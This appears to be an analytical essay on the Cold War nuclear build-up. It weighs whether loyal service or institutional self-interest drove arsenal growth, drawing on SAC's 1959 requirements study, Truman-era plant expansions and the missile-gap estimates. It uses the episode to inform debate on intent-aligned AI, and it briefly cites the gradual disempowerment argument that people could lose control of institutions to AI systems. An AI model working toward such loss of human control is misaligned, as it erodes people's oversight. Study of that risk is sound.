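# Loyal Service or Institutional Self-Interest: Explaining the Cold War Nuclear Build-up

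## Two explanations of the Cold War nuclear build-up and how to tell them apart

The Cold War nuclear build-up was the growth of the American and Soviet arsenals from a handful of bombs in 1945 to tens of thousands of warheads four decades later. The world total peaked in 1986 at more than 70,000 warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the nuclear powers have built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia built about 97 per cent of them.

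There are two broad explanations of why Cold War nuclear arsenals grew so large. The first is that soldiers, planners and engineers loyally pursued goals set by their leaders, and those goals required a great many weapons. The second is that the same people used their freedom from supervision to enlarge budgets, forces and factories. The choice between these explanations bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence. An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal, the person or body it serves, wants. Some argue that governments served by such systems would still race one another, and the nuclear build-up is a case we can use to check whether loyal service has ever produced a race.

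### The size and timing of the arsenals

The American arsenal grew early and fast. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, counts about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 and over 1,000 at the end of 1952. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, gives a lower figure of 720 for President Truman's last year in office. On either count, the United States added far more warheads in the next decade. The stockpile reached 25,540 in 1962, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), a net gain of six or seven warheads a day. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, then declined gradually, with a brief recovery in the mid-1970s, to 22,217 in 1989, and fell to 11,511 by 1993. Turnover was heavy throughout, and although the United States built some 66,500 warheads, it never had as many as half of them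 at once.

The Soviet build-up came later. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, Robert McNamara, who became US defence secretary in January 1961, recalled that the United States then had about 6,000 strategic warheads, meant for long-range attack on the enemy's homeland, and the Soviet Union about 300. By 1986 the Soviet Union had the larger stockpile. Subtracting the 23,317 American warheads and the few hundred each held by Britain, France and China from that year's world total leaves well over 40,000 Soviet ones. This is an estimate, since Moscow has published very little.

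The American arsenal grew fastest while the Soviet one was small. This is hard to explain if each side was matching what the other had, but easier to explain if each was matching what it feared the other might soon have.

Whether these numbers were too high depends on the purpose. In the year of the American peak, McNamara (1967) wrote in *Mutual Deterrence* that the alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. His standard was assured destruction, which means keeping enough weapons that would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Overbuilding means building more weapons than a stated goal requires, and 2,200 weapons looks like overbuilding for assured destruction, although a country would need to own considerably more than 400 weapons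 to be sure of delivering 400. A different goal is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm one's own country would suffer in a nuclear war, mainly through counterforce, or aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces and above all its nuclear forces. Even 2,200 weapons might be too few against a large and scattered set of such targets.

### Who gave the orders

An agent is a person or organisation that acts for a principal, and most people in the nuclear establishment were both agents and principals. A general, for example, is the president's agent and his own staff's principal. Voters delegate to a government, which in turn delegates to the armed forces. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) calls this nested delegation. In the United States, the armed forces answer to two parts of the government. Congress controls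 their size and equipment, while the president and the defence secretary control their use.

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traces how the president's instructions became a war plan. The president issued a broad directive. The defence secretary's office turned it into a policy paper of fewer than twenty pages, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, expanded that into an annex of about 250 pages, which included the criteria for damage. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) in Omaha, Nebraska, used these written instructions, called the guidance, to write the unified war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), whose first version dates from December 1960. The director of that staff oversaw the choice of targets. Under an arrangement set up by President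 Eisenhower, the director also commanded Strategic Air Command (SAC), whose bombers and land-based long-range missiles made up a large share of the weapons.

According to GAO, the war plan only indirectly affected how many weapons the country bought. Planners in Omaha worked out how best to use the weapons they had, and their target list and any shortfalls they found then fed into a separate process that set requirements. A bloated war plan and a bloated stockpile therefore need separate explanations, even if the first probably helped cause the second.

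### Loyal planners and demanding goals

Faithful service means pursuing the principal's goals as the principal intended them, even when this harms the agent's own interests. The argument that it explains the build-up rests on calculations that any honest planner would have had to make.

The planner's central quantity was damage expectancy, the probability, set in advance, that a given target will be destroyed to a given degree. GAO describes it as a function of the chances that a weapon arrives, detonates and does the desired damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weapon has a 70 per cent chance of doing all three. If weapons fail independently of one another, *n* of them aimed at the same target destroy it with probability 1 − 0.3ⁿ, which is 91 per cent for two weapons, 97 for three and 99 for four. A principal who wants 1,000 targets destroyed with 90 per cent confidence is therefore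 asking for 2,000 weapons, and one who wants 98 per cent confidence is asking for 4,000. The requirement can grow in this way even if nobody in Omaha wants a bigger air force.

Caution also raises the requirement. If the planner doubts the test results and assumes a 60 per cent chance of success for each weapon, meeting the 90 per cent standard takes three weapons a target, which raises the total from 2,000 to 3,000. GAO found that planners did tend to make such estimates conservatively because they wanted to be sure of meeting the objectives if war came. If a surprise attack might destroy half the force before it leaves the ground, every figure doubles.

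The planners' superiors had asked for this caution. Worst-case planning means sizing one's forces against the most dangerous enemy force thought possible rather than the most likely one. McNamara publicly required something close to it when he said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". The Department of Defense's paper on his thinking, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, likewise measures the force under the worst conditions for the outbreak of war that anyone could reasonably postulate. According to the paper, most of the disputes over numbers concerned the forces for damage limitation. Disputes are to be expected there, since every additional enemy missile is another target and the goal has no obvious stopping point.

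Presidents also gave the production orders. Truman approved large increases in the output of bomb material in 1949, 1950 and 1952, the last of which called for 50 per cent more plutonium and 150 per cent more enriched uranium. Njolstad finds that the underlying American aims, to deter war if possible and to win it if necessary, were remarkably stable over the whole Cold War. An agent who took the aim of winning seriously would have asked for many weapons.

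Scholars disagree about where such an aim came from. Murphy (2024), in *How States Muddle Through Deterrence Strategy*, argues that Eisenhower's advisers had no nuclear war to learn from, so they fell back on the familiar aims of conventional war, superiority and outright victory. He contrasts this with the view of the political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, who blame domestic politics, in which the party out of power gains by calling the current policy weak. On either account, any mistake was the principal's. An agent can serve a poor goal perfectly, so Glaser's distinction between rational and suboptimal arming does not by itself settle whether anyone was disloyal.

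### Bureaus that grow

Agency slack is the freedom an agent has to pursue its own interests because the principal cannot see or correct what it does. According to the second explanation, the nuclear establishment had a lot of this freedom and used it.

The best-known model of how that works comes from the economist William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). In his model, a bureaucrat wants the largest possible budget because salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. The bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, take it or leave it, rather than selling its output by the unit. Niskanen names the Department of Defense as a pure example. According to Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, which disputes the model, its key assumption is that the bureau knows what it can produce at what cost and the legislature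 does not.

In Niskanen's worked example, the public values each further unit of output at 200 − *Q*, where *Q* is the number of units so far, and the average cost of a unit is 75 + 0.25*Q*. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, where price equals average cost. The bureau produces about 167. By then the last unit costs 158 to make and is worth 33 to the public, but the legislature still accepts the package because the surplus value of the early units covers the loss on the late ones. An auditor would find no waste in how the bureau makes its 167 units, because it makes them as cheaply as anyone could, but it makes too many. In the nuclear case, the value of the first few hundred warheads, which nearly everyone in Washington wanted, would have offset the loss on thousands more that few people would have bought separately. Niskanen also expected such a bureau to promote its product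 by appealing to a military "requirement" that the country must meet regardless of cost.

Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the model's result holds only if the bureau can extract from its sponsor the full value of every unit. The bureau cannot do this if the defence secretary can find out what half the force would cost and buy that instead. How much the model explains therefore depends on what the secretary could find out.

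The political scientist Peter Feaver applied the same reasoning to soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003). *Agency Theory*, an essay on the book, explains that he calls a military "working" when it diligently does what civilians want, and "shirking" when it pursues something else, however energetically. Civilians are like a car owner who must ask a mechanic which repairs the car needs, when the mechanic earns more from the expensive ones. Exaggerating the threat to win a larger share of the budget is among the most likely forms of shirking. Whether officers try it depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', and on whether they expect to be caught and punished. Professional honour can also hold them back, so slack may exist without anyone exploiting it.

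There is good evidence that civilian oversight of nuclear war planning was weak. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) reports that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and that fewer still understood how presidential guidance became a number of warheads. GAO auditors, working for Congress, could not see the guidance documents or the details of the plans and had to rely largely on officials' descriptions. According to Burr, civilians did not properly scrutinize the planners in Omaha for decades, and the planners wrote plans without reference to instructions from Presidents Carter and Reagan on sparing cities and preparing limited strikes. This is shirking in Feaver's sense, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the arsenal, because a planner does not obtain another warhead by ignoring an order to spare a city.

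Rivalry between the armed services better explains the size of the build-up. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, puts it first among three forces behind the growth, ahead of the belief in technical superiority and a definition of deterrence so elastic that it could justify anything. Each service wanted nuclear weapons because they were, for a time, prestigious. Feaver's framework complicates this a little because he also counts rivalry among the checks on shirking. An admiral, for example, has good reason to tell the secretary that the Air Force is exaggerating.

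### Rules that nobody adds up

A third possibility is that many offices each followed a narrow rule and nobody added up the total. This could have produced the build-up even if no president demanded it and no general was greedy.

Suppose intelligence analysts have orders to list every site that might matter, so their list runs 20 per cent over the likely number. Targeters then add 20 per cent for weapons that may fail, the operations staff adds 20 per cent for losses on the ground, and the production office adds 20 per cent for spares and repairs. Each margin is defensible and follows an instruction. Together they more than double the requirement (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), although no official decided that the country should own twice as many bombs. Separate services that plan against the same target without consulting one another would have a similar effect.

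This differs from faithful service because each agent in the chain has only a fragment of the goal, and none pursues it as the principal meant it. It differs from the exploitation of slack because no agent gains by it or needs to gain for it to happen. A similar process appears in the gradual disempowerment argument about AI, according to which people could lose control of their institutions even though no single system disobeys.

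### Why one request can fit both motives

In 1956 and 1957 Lieutenant General James Gavin, the US Army's head of research and development, told a committee of Congress that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, nearly five times the largest stockpile the country ever had. According to Norris, the total was 106,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defence and 20,000 to support allies, and Gavin estimated that a typical field army might use 423 in one day of intense combat. An officer could get to such a figure by multiplication whether he was loyally preparing for a long nuclear war on land or his service was competing with the Air Force and the Navy for nuclear missions.

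The officers' own beliefs do little to help tell the two explanations apart. Niskanen thought his model would fit even officials who cared little about money and a great deal about the public interest, because they too need large budgets to serve it. Feaver assumes that officers prefer overwhelming superiority on the battlefield and dislike risking lives needlessly, but it is hard to say whether these preferences are self-interested or part of the job. Blankshain notes that civilians and soldiers mostly disagree about the means to national security rather than the end. A general who sincerely believes that more bombers make the country safer will press for them whether he is working or shirking.

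### Four tests and a request for 100 bombs

The circumstances of a request for weapons do more to distinguish the two explanations than the request itself. Suppose a bomber command has 800 bombs for 400 enemy airfields, two for each. Each bomb has a 70 per cent chance of success, and guidance requires a 90 per cent chance for each airfield. The command asks for 100 more bombs, saying that intelligence has found 50 new airfields.

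The first thing to check is what the instructions said. If the guidance orders the destruction of every enemy airfield, the 100 bombs follow from it and the request looks like faithful service. If the guidance names 400 airfields and no others, the command is asking to do something nobody told it to do. Often the wording will be too loose to settle the question, and loose wording itself creates slack. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Harnly (2021) found that a tightly drafted law stopped the US Air Force from retiring its A-10 attack aircraft, while a vaguer one let it build the new Space Force largely as it saw fit.

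The next test is whether the agent went beyond its instructions. Suppose 30 of the 50 new airfields are grass strips that no bomber can use, and the command's own staff put them on the list. An anxious planner might do this as readily as an ambitious one, so the pattern of such departures is more revealing than the fact that they occurred. Honest errors should sometimes lead to fewer bombs, whereas a command trying to increase its budget will err upwards nearly every time. Cases where the goal and the agent's interest conflict are more revealing still. If the Navy offers to cover the new airfields from submarines, a faithful command will give up its claim to the 100 bombs, while one that suddenly finds serious faults in submarines probably had another motive.

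We must also ask whether the principal knew and could have corrected it, and knowledge comes in degrees. A defence secretary may see only a line that reads "requirement: 900", or he may also see the list of airfields behind it. He may have analysts who can rework the sum, and enough political strength to refuse a popular general. If he had all of this and signed, the 100 bombs were his decision, whatever the command hoped to gain. If he had only the line, there was slack, but we would still need to show that the command used it. Sometimes the military is the side that lacks information. Njolstad records that Truman kept the exact size of the stockpile from his own military planners, so it would be unfair to call it shirking when they wrote war plans against far more targets than there were bombs.

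The last test is whether the requirement falls when a fresh team redoes the work with the same goal. Using the same guidance, the same 90 per cent standard and the same photographs, the team strikes out the grass strips, keeps 20 new airfields and arrives at 840 bombs, so 60 of the 100 disappear. Had it arrived at 900 again, anyone who disliked the number would have to dispute the goal. The goal must stay fixed because lowering the standard from 90 per cent to 70 would also reduce the total. One bomb would then be enough for each of the 450 airfields, but the cut to 450 bombs would reflect a decision by those who set the goal and would not be evidence about the command.

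A lower bomb count after reworking does not prove self-interest either, unless the agent also went beyond its instructions. Perhaps one office had a standing rule to list every airstrip above a certain length, and another had a rule to assign two bombs to everything listed. Reworking could then remove 60 bombs even though nobody had broken a rule, which would indicate that no one had checked the combined effect of the offices' work.

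Niskanen thought his theory was especially hard to test on a sole producer such as the Department of Defense. He suggested comparing such a producer with itself at another date or with its counterpart in another country. Nuclear history allows both comparisons. GAO notes that the Pentagon began a major review of its own targeting in November 1989, and the Soviet Union and China built their arsenals under very different governments.

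## How the Strategic Air Command set its bomb requirements in the 1950s

During the 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned most of the long-range nuclear attack that the United States would make in a general war, and told its superiors how many bombs the attack would need. The fullest surviving record of how it calculated that number is its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956), a document of more than 800 pages produced while General Curtis LeMay was in command. The National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University, published the study in 2015 with a commentary by William Burr. Government censors deleted the numbers of bombs but left most of the reasoning.

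### From a list of places to an order for bombs

In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs told the major commands to estimate the atomic weapons they would need in 1959 and to settle any overlapping claims to targets. The Joint Chiefs had to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the bombs, on what to produce.

SAC worked from an intelligence estimate that there would be 5,975 targets in 4,500 places in 1959. It set 3,400 aim points, fewer than the number of targets because one bomb can destroy several neighbouring installations. Only 2,345 of the aim points had a known location. The other 1,055, nearly a third, stood for sites that SAC believed existed but had not precisely located, or that analysts expected to exist by 1959.

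The command then ranked the targets. Its first task was to destroy Soviet air power, and its second was the "systematic destruction" of the industry and government that supported the war. The Joint Chiefs instead sorted targets under separate headings for nuclear forces, conventional forces, and cities with their industry. SAC called their objectives "basic and valid" but counted parts of all three as air power, including control centres, fuel stores and aircraft factories. Burr points out that none of Moscow's 12 airbases ranked among the top 400, but under SAC's definition any of the city's 11 airframe-related sites or 16 fuel stores could justify a hydrogen bomb early in the war. SAC listed more than 1,100 airfields and 1,200 cities in all. It included "population" among the targets in every city that Burr checked, without explaining why.

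For air power targets, SAC wanted a 90 per cent chance that every building above ground would collapse, and it wanted craters in the runways. It accepted 75 per cent for a single target if the surrounding complex averaged 90, and 50 to 70 per cent in Eastern Europe. A bomb must explode at or near the ground to make a crater, which produces far more fallout than an explosion in the air. SAC acknowledged the danger to friendly countries but ranked winning the air battle above everything else. It assigned its largest bombs to these targets, with yields from 1.7 to 9 megatons. One megaton is about 70 times the Hiroshima explosion. SAC also counted only blast damage. Burr draws here on the scholar Lynn Eden, who argues that Air Force planners habitually ignored fire and radiation. Under SAC's method, a factory that was certain to burn down still required a bigger bomb, or a second one, if the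 blast might leave its walls standing.

To convert aim points into a bomb requirement, SAC first calculated how many weapons had to reach the target, given their power and accuracy, and then how many it had to own for that many to get there. The second calculation allowed for duds, gross aiming errors, aircraft that turned back, aircraft shot down and bombs lost at their bases. The actual allowances remain secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an airfield requires two bombs to reach it and explode, and that 90 per cent of bombers avoid a breakdown, 80 per cent get past the defences, 95 per cent of bombs work and 75 per cent of the force survives an attack on its bases. Only 51 per cent of the bombs would then reach the target and explode, so SAC would need nearly four for that airfield, or just under three if it ignored losses at the bases.

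SAC calculated its requirements twice, once assuming unlimited nuclear material (Part I) and once within a ceiling set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Part II). General Alfred Gruenther, the American commander in Europe, explained this format in a letter sent with his own command's reply, which is preserved in the Joint Chiefs' *1959 Atomic Weapons Requirement Study* (1956). He warned them not to treat his Part II as his requirement, because it provided only one weapon per target and nothing for failures. SAC's ceiling was equivalent to 69 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The command calculated that this would assure the destruction of only 1,209 aim points, even if no bombs were lost at their bases. With the same mix of weapons, the full list of 3,400 would have required nearly three times as much material.

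SAC also asked for a 60-megaton bomb, though the largest the United States ever stockpiled was 25 megatons. The Joint Chiefs had restricted the study to a fixed set of weapons, so SAC left the 60-megaton bomb out of its totals and listed it as an additional requirement.

The Defense Department then passed its requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission. In a report collected by the advocacy group ICAAD, the Commission said its 1958 schedule was firm and based on those requirements. But supply also shaped the requirements. A 1956 staff paper in the National Security Archive collection recommended that the July guidance to the Commission make only technical changes, in line with what the Commission thought it could produce. The Air Force argued that this guidance could go ahead without the commands' studies, and the Joint Chiefs then let the commands submit them late. The size of the plants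 therefore limited that summer's guidance, and SAC's list did not determine it. Most of the decisions about plants were several years old.

### The plants Truman approved

In July 1949, in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council*, Truman ordered a review of a coming military request for more bombs, which would cost at least $300 million for construction and $60 million a year for operation. He asked three senior officials whether the extra bombs would add enough security to justify the money, and told them to consider the calculations behind the military's estimates. He also asked them to avoid "preoccupation with technical details", which made a close check of those calculations less likely.

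President Truman started the next expansion himself. In August 1950, six weeks into the Korean War, he ordered a study of how to increase output immediately. In October he approved $1.4 billion for new plant. According to a history in the ICAAD collection, this equalled the cost of everything the wartime bomb project had built.

The largest expansion, in January 1952, began in Congress. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy, had pressed for more production, and the Joint Chiefs drew up their requirements in response. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the President* (1952) summarises the meeting at which Truman approved the expansion. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, explained that the existing and planned plants would meet the services' minimum requirement in 1965, and that spending another $5 billion would meet it five years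 sooner. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, justified the requirement by the Soviet targets that had to be destroyed. He wanted a considerable margin on top because the Air Force knew less about these targets than it had known about Germany's.

Truman asked how the programme would affect the rest of rearmament and whether a disarmament agreement was likely. His director of defence mobilization asked whether the existing plants could produce more. The summary does not record anyone asking how the Air Force had counted the targets. Truman approved the programme and had the same officials reconsider it that spring. He repeatedly examined the cost of the requirement but not how it was derived, and he defended the programme in a letter of 29 May preserved by the Truman Library (1952).

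### Why Eisenhower did not stop the growth

Eisenhower inherited these plants and built a strategy around their output. According to the *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*, a Commission official told him after the 1952 election that the existing complex, with the very large additions under construction, would have an impressive capacity. His defence policy, called the New Look, sought forces the country could afford for a long time. It centred on massive retaliation, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as reliance on air power and the threat of a full nuclear counterattack. This was the president's own policy. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief, thought it inadequate and opposed the resulting cuts to the Army, and Eisenhower did not reappoint him, according to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998).

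The best-known account of what followed is the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), which covers American nuclear strategy from 1945 to 1960. In a later paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), Rosenberg argued that presidents placed almost no limits on nuclear planning. A 1948 policy left the president to decide whether to use atomic weapons and the military to plan for their use as it judged best. The National Security Council had meant to settle when and how the country might use atomic weapons, but it endorsed an Air Force paper that argued against limiting the military's options. The Air Force thus helped write its own loose instructions, though civilian planners, including George Kennan of the State Department, agreed to them.

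According to Rosenberg's evidence, target lists and the stockpile then grew together. Early plans concentrated on cities, which are limited in number. A 1948 plan listed 70, and a 1950 plan described in another National Security Archive collection listed 123. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave first priority to the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs. This made every airfield a bomber might use a target, and by 1955 planners had identified about 960. Better intelligence kept adding more. Meanwhile, new designs used less nuclear material per bomb, so the same supply of material made more bombs. The stockpile rose from 2,280 in 1955 to 12,305 in 1959 and passed 22,000 in 1961.

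More bombs also spared SAC from choosing among targets. In 1948 it had only 35 bombers that could carry an atomic weapon, and it planned to send them all at once so that enough would get through Soviet defences. It kept this method after 1955, when it had about 1,200 bombers ready, so the Joint Chiefs' order of priorities made little difference to what SAC would attack.

Rosenberg offers several reasons why Eisenhower let this continue. The president wanted Soviet leaders to have no doubt that he would use nuclear weapons if they attacked the United States or Europe, and he thought that making war more terrible would make it less likely. He also knew that any explicit limit would help the Democrats in Congress, who were accusing him of falling behind in bombers and later in missiles. He turned down narrower instructions as early as October 1953, when Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the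 Joint Chiefs, proposed a graduated policy of striking attacking military forces first and keeping unrestricted bombing for retaliation. Eisenhower was satisfied with the existing wording, under which nuclear weapons were as available as any other munitions.

According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower told his defence officials in early 1959 that the stockpile projected for 1968 was astronomical. He said the fallout from America's own weapons might destroy the United States and the whole Northern Hemisphere. He wanted to replace the word "requirements" with "estimates under bad conditions", because Congress treated a stated requirement as sacred. But he added that he was expressing doubts, not issuing a directive.

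The defence department's estimates always exceeded the available plutonium by a wide margin, and Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, said at the same meeting that it had to raise them considerably to obtain even "a small bite". This is direct evidence of padding, but McElroy was one of the president's own appointees, and he also said that his department had cut the figures well below what the services and the Joint Chiefs had submitted. Military witnesses had then told Congress that they needed more small weapons than the department was requesting, and the joint committee criticized the department for asking too little.

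### What the Army and the Navy asked for

Each service described the danger in a way that favoured its own forces. SAC stressed the airfields and industries deep inside the Soviet Union, and noted in its 1956 study that only SAC could reach most of its targets. The Air Force's budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, which the Cato Institute (2013) calculates as an increase of about a quarter after inflation. The Army, which fared worst under massive retaliation, expected intense nuclear fighting on land, and General Gavin's figure of 151,000 weapons reflected that. The Army also expected wars too small for nuclear weapons, and these would require more soldiers.

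The Navy asked for a much smaller strategic attack. In August 1956 it began to study the fewest targets whose threatened destruction would deter the Soviet Union. It later proposed a force to match, built around Polaris, a missile launched from submarines that were hard to find. *How Much is Enough?*, from the National Security Archive, reports that officials told Eisenhower's budget director in early 1960 that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, "sufficient to destroy all of Russia". He asked why the country then needed the other missiles, the bombers and the overseas bases, and was told that this was someone else's problem. A small target list would have suited the Navy, since its submarines could cover it and the savings on bombers could pay for the limited wars the Navy expected to fight. The Navy's analysis could still be right, but its restraint is no better evidence of loyal service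 than SAC's large requirements are of self-interest.

Some officers changed their views when they changed jobs. Radford had strongly doubted the value of atomic bombing as a senior admiral in the late 1940s, but he championed massive retaliation as Eisenhower's chairman of the Joint Chiefs. His successor, General Nathan Twining, came from the Air Force but broke with it over its call for a crash missile programme, according to the historian Walter Poole's preface to Fairchild's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*. Perhaps both men served the president faithfully once they worked directly for him. But Eisenhower chose them, presumably in part because they agreed with him, so their careers are only suggestive evidence.

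### How much of the requirement came from SAC

In outline, SAC's plan followed its instructions. Eisenhower's first war aim in 1954 was a victory that would ensure the survival of the United States, and in 1956 his defence secretary ruled that any general war would be nuclear from the outset. The Joint Chiefs had made Soviet nuclear forces the top targeting priority six years before SAC wrote its study. A loyal bomber command with these orders would have had to plan to strike hundreds of airfields and to allow for losses, since its own bases were an obvious target.

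The instructions did not obviously require 90 per cent collapse, the highest suitable yield on each air power target, or a definition of air power that covered so much of Moscow. SAC presented the damage standards as following from its own targeting concept. The Joint Chiefs' directive, still secret when Burr wrote, may have contained its own standard, but SAC cited none. The request for a 60-megaton bomb plainly went beyond the directive. SAC put all of this in writing to its superiors, so concealment is an unlikely explanation.

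Most of these choices raised the requirement, which fits the budget explanation, but some lowered it. SAC relaxed its damage standards in Eastern Europe, agreed with other commands to minimize duplicate strikes, and left out base losses when it worked under the uranium ceiling. It gave up little by leaving out base losses, because it assumed that the Joint Chiefs would supply extra bombs from their own reserve. SAC seems more like a command convinced that the first hours would decide the war than one inventing targets to justify more bombers, although that conviction also served its interests.

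SAC's superiors knew enough to object to its requirements. By 1957 Army and Navy planners had jointly argued that SAC was assigning more weapons than it needed to the installations on its list. In March 1958 Time's *DEFENSE* reported that the word "overkill" was becoming common in the Pentagon. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, attended a briefing on a study of nuclear war and discussed SAC's plans with the secretary of state afterward. The claim that SAC planned to over-destroy targets "seems to be borne out", he said in *Oral Presentation of the Annual Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee*. The study assumed that 100 megatons would be assigned to Moscow and about 66 would arrive. Several kinds of missile would hit the city before SAC's bombers reached it, so part of this excess came from separate forces covering the same target.

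In the spring of 1958 Eisenhower came close to ordering a recalculation when he asked for a study of the minimum adequate deterrent. The committee that carried it out, chaired by General Thomas Hickey, reported in February 1960. It kept the administration's aim of prevailing in a war rather than merely deterring one. Rosenberg told the Naval Historical Center that the committee recommended a mixture of military and urban targets similar to SAC's but smaller. Since the committee shared SAC's goal, its smaller list suggests some overbuilding even for that goal. But it endorsed SAC's general design, so most of the disagreement between SAC and its critics was about the goal. Nobody can yet calculate how many excess bombs there were, because SAC's totals remain secret.

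Judging by the timing of the growth, the presidents bear more of the responsibility for it. Truman approved his last great expansion of the production plants four years before SAC wrote down its 1956 criteria, and those plants made much of the material for the bombs of the late 1950s. Many of the bombs were not for SAC. The number allocated to NATO's commanders for their war plans rose from 80 in 1952 to more than 3,500 in 1958, after the allies fell short of their targets for conventional forces and adopted a nuclear strategy. SAC's criteria mainly affected how many bombs it assigned to each target and how powerful they were. They also kept the stated requirement so far above the supply that the Air Force could report a shortage however many bombs the Commission delivered.

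## The missile gap estimates, 1957–1961

The missile gap was the belief, common in Washington between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In fact, the Soviet Union never led during those years. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960, and the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of 1960.

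The episode is a good test of whether worst-case planning was honest caution or institutional interest, because several agencies with different budgets at stake judged much the same evidence and set out their numbers in National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA drafted the estimates, and the intelligence offices of the armed services, the State Department and other bodies either agreed or recorded a dissent.

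### Four years of estimates

The early forecasts were fairly good. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the estimates made between 1954 and March 1957 put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik in October. By December the agencies had moved the expected date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They also estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but Garthoff gives the actual number that year as four.

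At first the agencies largely agreed because their analysts were working out the earliest dates by which the Soviet Union could have 100 or 500 missiles, which were arbitrary round numbers, according to Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). The agencies split around the end of 1959, when the CIA concluded from pauses and failures in Soviet testing that there was no crash programme. The Air Force thought the pauses meant that the Soviet Union had finished testing and was preparing to deploy.

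US intelligence agencies disagreed widely in the August 1960 estimate, published in the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The CIA's director expected the Soviets to have about 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force expected 700, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The State Department's intelligence office and the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, took positions between those of the CIA and the Air Force.

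The table gives each agency's estimates, from three dates, of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961. The first column draws on the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the second on the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the third on the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

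| Agency | August 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | at least 120 | about 50 |
| State Department | 150–200 | 75–125 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "a few" | 10–25 |

Satellite photographs were the main reason the estimates fell between June and September 1961. Analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half the likely deployment areas, so they allowed for sites they had missed. But they could see that the Soviet Union had built very few sites for its first ICBM and was waiting for a better one. The first missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas and awkward to deploy. In June 1961 the Air Force had forecast 1,150 Soviet launchers for mid-1965, but according to Garthoff the force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965.

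### Why a careful analyst might guess high

As late as June 1961, American intelligence had not positively identified any Soviet ICBM launch site apart from the test range. Either there were almost none, or the Soviet Union had hidden them in the large areas that American spy planes had never photographed. According to Garthoff, analysts facing this kind of doubt usually leaned towards the worst plausible case, because they believed that underestimating the threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance.

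The State Department's intelligence chief made the fullest argument for this approach in his June 1961 dissent. He thought a Soviet force of 200 launchers was definitely less likely than one of 100, but wanted the estimate to include the higher figure. He argued that leaving it out did policymakers a disservice, because they needed to know the largest force they could not rule out.

A president had good reasons to want an estimate of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. The analysts calculated that about 50 would let it explode a warhead over each of the 25 main American metropolitan areas. About 100 would give it a moderate chance of severely damaging SAC's air bases in a surprise attack, and about 200 would extend that threat to the less protected American missile sites. A president who planned for 50 launchers and faced 200 might lose most of the force he was relying on to retaliate.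 He might also have little notice, because the analysts often learned the scale of a Soviet construction programme a year or more after it had begun.

Until 1960 the government routinely used estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that he was presenting for the first time an estimate of how many it probably would build. Some of his listeners preferred the old method. Stoertz recalled that Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, accused the administration of falsifying intelligence to balance the budget. Worst-case figures also suited Senator John F. Kennedy, who relied on the Air Force's numbers in his 1960 presidential campaign. An intelligence officer who produced a high estimate was therefore giving some elected leaders what they had asked for.

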